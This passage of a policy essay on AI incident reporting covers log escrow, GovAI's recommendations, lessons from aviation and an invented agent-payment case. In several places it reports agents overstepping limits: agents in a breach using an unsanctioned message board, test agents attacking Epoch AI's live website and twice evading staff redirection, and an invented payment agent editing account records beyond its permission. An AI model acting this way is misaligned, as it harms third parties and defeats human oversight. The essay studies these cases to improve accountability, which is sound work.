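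An embedded evaluator is someone from an outside organisation who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems. After the breach became public, METR and Redwood examined one week of events. An evaluator working there since May might have seen the unsanctioned message board while agents were still learning to use it. The arrangement works only if the evaluator can choose what to examine and publish findings without the developer's permission. Evaluators should also be able to copy evidence outside the company, because otherwise a developer that ends the contract would keep everything they had found.

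Government custody would best protect records from deletion, but it would put customers' private messages and trade secrets in one place, held by a body that may bring charges. Demanding specific records after an incident carries less risk than collecting them routinely, but it works only if the records still exist.

Escrow can prevent a developer from blocking access to its logs. The developer would encrypt each day's logs, send them to an independent organisation, and split the key so that no party could open them alone. Suppose the key is 42, and the developer picks the line *y* = 42 + 5*x*, whose value at *x* = 0 is the key. The developer keeps the value at *x* = 1, which is 47, gives the escrow organisation the value at *x* = 2, which is 52, and gives the regulator the value at *x* = 3, which is 57. The escrow organisation and the regulator can combine their values to find the slope,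 57 − 52 = 5, and then the key, 52 − 2 × 5 = 42. The regulator can't work out the key from 57 alone, because lines with any value at *x* = 0 can pass through that point. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one party's value reveals nothing about the key.

Text logs are small, so storing a second copy with an independent body costs little. A second copy of a powerful model's weights would make the model easier to steal, so the developer should keep the weights and give that body only a hash, which would later prove that the preserved model is the one that acted.

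No single custodian can do all of this well. A workable division would leave full records with the developer and the deployer. For agents that can reach the internet, spend money or use other people's accounts, sealed copies of the text logs would also be held in escrow. After a serious incident, an investigator not chosen by the developer would get the key. The escrow organisation would need funding that developers could not withdraw if they disliked a finding.

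### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face reports and shortly before Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip. It argues that the public has learned about recent incidents from independent research and voluntary disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators, when existing reporting laws should have brought them out reliably. It asks policymakers to:

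1. make near misses reportable
2. cover incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models
3. require independent investigation of the more serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for those who report
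7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would probably have made the Hugging Face breach and the warning signs before it reportable in California. The third could have let investigators start in May. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents were in its systems without waiting for OpenAI to contact it.

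Mandatory reporting of near misses is the hardest of the seven to write into law. An agent that tries to use a forbidden tool and is refused has arguably had a near miss, and a large company may log thousands of these a day. Requiring a report for each one would overwhelm the recipient, but a company allowed to decide which ones matter could leave out the embarrassing ones. A specific trigger for reporting, such as any unauthorised connection from a test environment to the internet, would be easier to enforce.

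The safe harbour is the most politically contentious, for the reason Flores gave. The idea is older than this summer's breaches. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of bond, in which developers pay money in advance and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The bond would give a company a reason to report that doesn't depend on excusing what it did. It would work only if someone could discover the incidents a company had kept quiet about, which requires evidence from outside the company.

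## Which lessons carry over to AI deployment

Most proposals for reporting AI incidents take aviation as their model. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) objected that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which do nothing to prevent incidents. Shrishak wanted developers, designers and deployers to be given incentives to share near misses as well, through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive channel like aviation's.

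Near misses are worth collecting. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But they think it unclear whether aviation's voluntary schemes would suit AI. The railway scheme C3RS had the same host as aviation's ASRS and a similar promise of confidentiality, yet few railways joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. If the aviation model worked poorly for railways, it makes sense to check which of the conditions it depends on hold for AI.

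### Protection needs a penalty to lift

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can lose their certificate for a time, so the FAA can encourage pilots to report such mistakes by offering to waive the penalty. Regulators usually can't offer AI developers the same incentive when an agent exceeds its instructions without hurting anyone, because there is usually no fine to waive.

Companies have other reasons not to share incidents. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes a collective action problem in which a developer that shares its incidents damages its own reputation and can't trust its competitors to share theirs. Companies also worry about lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the other side in a lawsuit couldn't obtain the report. The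 survey recorded only what physicians said they would do, but it suggests that this protection matters to people who fear being sued.

The lesson therefore carries over, but protection has to address lawsuits and reputation as well as fines. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would not stop private lawsuits.

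A legislature could also create the missing penalty by fining developers whose agents leave a test environment, and waive the fine for those that report promptly. The terms would have to differ from those of the FAA's waiver for pilots, which is unavailable to anyone with a violation in the previous five years. A company running millions of tasks a day might become ineligible under that rule within a week. It would be better to withdraw protection when a fault recurs because the company didn't fix it after the first report.

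### A company is not a pilot

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes his own ASRS report in CircleID. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, so he couldn't tell whether he was "cleared" or should "remain clear". He didn't need anyone's permission to report it. A company's report would normally go through managers, lawyers and press officers, who each have a reason to shorten it.

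The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants, according to the full version of Wei and Heim's study. Labour unions help run some of them, notably the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Few AI engineers have a union to negotiate what happens to their reports.

Engineers' accounts would still be useful, because a log of an agent's actions leaves out much of what people did. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October 2026 in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, looking for answers that didn't exist. Staff redirected them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice. Trajectory disclosed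 that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight, which a record of the agents' tool calls would not have shown.

Confidential reporting could carry over to AI if engineers, testers and deployers' staff could report directly to an outside organization. It would not carry over in a scheme that accepts reports only from companies. De-identifying reports would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. A report about an unreleased AI model may point to one company and a team of ten. Unless the danger is urgent, the organization could hold such a report until similar ones arrive from elsewhere.

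### Evidence outside the company

Controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, and a crash leaves wreckage. After an AI agent escapes, however, companies decide what to report, when and how, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Public databases don't fill the gap because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they hold only what somebody has published or volunteered. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation but has no investigators. The database's editors ask developers and deployers to respond to incidents. Since they began asking, only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response. The database depends on the media, so this figure doesn't show how often companies respond to incidents in general.

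Outsiders have more leverage when an agent reaches their systems. Epoch AI published its own account on the same day as Trajectory. Neely argues that knowing the other party would publish did more to encourage honesty than any law. That is plausible, but he concedes that both organisations are small and had reputational reasons to be open.

A cloud platform can hold a second record of a model's use. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that Google's Vertex AI service logs prompts and replies for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's retention policy. But anyone can run a model with public weights on their own computer, where no platform keeps a log.

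Voluntary reporting, which aviation relies on, fails for AI agents that act only inside a developer's systems, because nobody outside would notice a missing report. It works better when the agent interacts with a bank, website or cloud service that keeps records. People remain useful witnesses even where monitoring is good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

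### Many operations instead of one

Aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, while AI can be used anywhere. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, gives this as the reason for building a more flexible system than aviation's. Every airliner has an altitude and an airspeed, so regulators can list the parameters to record. No comparable list would suit both a tutoring chatbot and an agent that approves loans. Reviewing reports would be harder too. Retired pilots and controllers can judge most of the reports ASRS receives, but no single team could judge both a wrong drug dose and an unfair loan refusal.

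Pesticides pose a similar problem because they harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the food. Wei and Heim describe a reporting system that includes poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies. Such a system can become too complicated. In American cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

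In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that the law require organisations to report certain AI incidents, while voluntary and public channels collect the rest. CSET favours this mixture because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. One authority would set a minimum list of facts for every report, and agencies could adapt it to their own fields. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, as investigation boards do in transport.

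Central analysis therefore carries over to AI, but with reports written in a common form and read by specialists. Reports would also need a shared way to identify each fault. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives each published software flaw an identifier that every industry can use. A similar system for AI would allow a hospital's report to be matched with a bank's report about the same fault.

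### Other people's secrets in the log

A cockpit voice recorder captures a few professionals who know it is there, while an AI log may contain a patient's symptoms or a company's unpublished accounts, typed by someone who may not know anybody keeps a copy. Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities. Sidhu and colleagues warn of attacks that re-identify people in pseudonymised data. Someone who has told a chatbot their job, home town and illness may be easy to recognise.

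Aviation's method for handling private recordings also works for AI. A trusted person examines the recordings for a limited purpose and tells others only what they need to know. Avin and colleagues proposed similar auditors for AI, who would see restricted data and release conclusions or anonymised results. But pilots' unions negotiated the limits on how flight data is used, and AI users have no union, so the law would have to limit how their data is used.

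Routine analysis of every flight carries over less well to AI, because reading every conversation would amount to surveillance. Software could instead check every tool call and permission, which usually contain less private text, and leave conversations sealed unless something goes wrong. This would miss harm done through conversation alone, such as bad medical advice, so deployers would still depend on users to report it.

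### One fault in many copies

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so the same circumstances can lead many of them into the same mistake within hours, whereas two pilots with the same training make different mistakes on different days. The nearest equivalent in aviation is a design or manufacturing defect. The FAA grounded 171 similar Boeings the day after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

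Aviation's argument for pooling data applies even more strongly to AI deployment. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A business that runs 1,000 tasks a month would see it about once in eight years on average. If all the model's users together run ten million tasks a day, the mistake would happen about 100 times a day. No single deployer could learn much from its own experience, but anyone who could search all the logs would find plenty of cases within a day.

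Aviation's timetable is too slow for AI. NASA holds a railway report for at least 30 days, and in that time a mistake that an AI system makes 100 times a day would happen 3,000 times. A credible report would need to trigger a search of the developer's logs the same day, and the developer would need to be able to switch off the faulty function for every customer.

Shared faults also complicate the statistics. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Recording the fault once, with a running count of its occurrences, would show both that the failures share a fault and how often they occur. It would also stop a widely used model from looking dangerous merely because it has more users.

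### Would protection shield companies?

Immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who hides a dangerous habit may die because of it, but a developer's managers decide how much testing to pay for, may profit from doing less, and seldom suffer the harm themselves. Immunity could let them take less care. Wei and Heim add that a relationship as close as the FAA's with airlines could raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees.

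There is also some evidence that mandatory reporting works. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on US state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

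One reply is to keep incident reports separate from decisions about liability. According to Ansari, Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU's AI reporting rules should do this, and that independent authorities should investigate incidents, as they do in aviation. A company would still be answerable for harm, but anyone bringing a case against it would have to prove that case without the company's report. The FAA can use radar data to prove a case without a report. In an AI case, the best evidence may be the developer's own logs, so protecting reports is defensible only if courts can still obtain those logs.

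Wei and Heim reply that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals require opposite designs. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that lets members of the public prompt a regulator's audit. They also warn that, without any protection, companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

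Protection might not reduce accountability much, since there is little now. Richards and colleagues found that incidents were no more likely to draw a formal response when there was an identifiable company to blame, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew few responses or none. A critic could reasonably answer that lawmakers should strengthen accountability before granting exceptions to it.

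Accascina is more concerned with who receives the reports. He objects that SAFE has no public host like NASA, and suggests in CircleID that bodies such as the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, help define incidents and spread the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He warns against delaying this, because the private-sector system for managing internet addresses took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy. But these bodies would not receive the reports, so his proposal would still leave reporters without a host like NASA.

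A workable compromise would protect voluntary reports of near misses, require reports of serious harm, and let victims use the logs as evidence in lawsuits. Protecting near-miss reports sacrifices little, because a near miss has no victim to compensate.

### Why organisations may not learn from good data

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) expresses hope that AI developers can become "high reliability organizations". Researchers use this term for organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that do dangerous work but have few accidents because of their training, backup systems and constant attention to small failures. Two well-known books give reasons for doubt.

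The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Such systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. Safety devices can make this worse by adding parts.

Perrow began with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was also a failure to learn from a near miss. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had stuck open and operators had wrongly shut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors understood the danger and wrote a memo asking the company to send operators new instructions. The company had good data and a correct analysis, but it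 still had not sent the instructions when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at nearly full power.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's pessimism and its more hopeful rival against the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he found more close calls than the hopeful view would predict, and several obstacles to learning from them. All of them could arise with AI:

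- The evidence is ambiguous. If a control stops an agent at the last moment, one manager sees a near miss and another sees proof that the control works.
- People fight over blame. The developer can point to the permissions that the deployer granted, and the deployer can point to the model.
- Staff who fear punishment report inaccurately or not at all.
- Secrecy keeps the lesson from people who need it, whether the reason is national security or a trade secret.

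A confidential channel mainly reduces fear of punishment. An independent investigator could help with ambiguity and blame, and a duty to publish could reduce secrecy. A reporting scheme with neither may therefore collect excellent reports but lead to little change.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because its supporters can always say that a system with no accident has not had one yet. Commercial aviation is complex and often tightly coupled, and it has learned a great deal. But a company may not share its industry's good habits. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that Boeing's own culture led to irresponsible decisions, even though the industry is known for its safety culture.

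Perrow's theory also gives a practical reason to loosen the coupling. For example, if a bank waits a day before completing an agent's unusual payments, somebody has time to catch a mistake that nobody had predicted from earlier reports.

### A reversed payment

In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It may pay any account already on file, but a person must approve any new account. An invoice arrives with unfamiliar bank details. The agent looks up the supplier, mistakes it for a company with a similar name, changes the account on file and pays $8,400 to the wrong firm. A bookkeeper notices the next morning, and the bank reverses the payment.

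The agent breached a limit, so this was an incident, although nobody lost money. No law would require a report, since the payment caused no serious harm and the model did not deceive its developer. The AI Incident Database's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, would cover the case as a "near harm event", but the people who run the database would first have to learn of it.

Five steps would turn the mistake into a lesson for other companies:

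| Step | Who does it in aviation | Who could do it for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | NASA receives it from the individual | No institution yet: public databases offer no comparable protection, and SAFE is a draft |
| Sealed log | The airline preserves the recording, and the NTSB collects it after an accident | No institution yet: software can seal a log, but no established body holds the copies |
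| Access decision | A gatekeeper for routine data, a court in a lawsuit | Courts only: no gatekeeper yet |
| Joint analysis | MITRE, through ASIAS | No standing institution yet: outside experts work case by case |
| Published lesson | NASA, through alerts and CALLBACK | Partial: databases and companies publish, but nobody has the job of warning every user |

Suppose these institutions existed. The bookkeeper reports the payment to the host that day and adds context missing from the logs. Two weeks earlier, a manager had let the agent edit suppliers' records itself because approvals had been holding up payments at the end of each month. An analyst phones to check the details, then removes the names.

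Filing the report locks three logs: the wholesaler's record of the agent's tool calls, the developer's copy of the agent's inputs and outputs, and the bank's record of the payment. Each company sends a hash of its log to an escrow organisation, and the wholesaler and developer also send sealed copies. The bank keeps its own log, which neither the wholesaler nor the developer can alter.

The logs contain staff emails and suppliers' bank details, so a gatekeeper opens only the trajectory for this payment, masks the account numbers and records who has seen it. If the money had been lost and the wholesaler had sued, a judge would decide on access and could order the release of the logs while keeping the bookkeeper's report confidential.

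The analyst finds that two permissions, each reasonable alone, had together let the agent pay anybody. The developer then searches its other customers' tool calls for tasks in which an agent changed a supplier's account and paid that supplier straight afterwards. It finds 40 among two million payment tasks. The businesses check them and find that nine payments, including the wholesaler's, went to the wrong account, which makes 4.5 known wrong payments of this kind per million tasks. Staff had reported only two of the nine (22%).

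The host publishes the lesson without naming the wholesaler: an agent that can edit a payee's details should not be able to pay that payee until a person approves the change. It also sends this advice to the developer and to companies that supply payment software for agents. Three months later the developer repeats the search, and the host publishes the new rate beside the old one.
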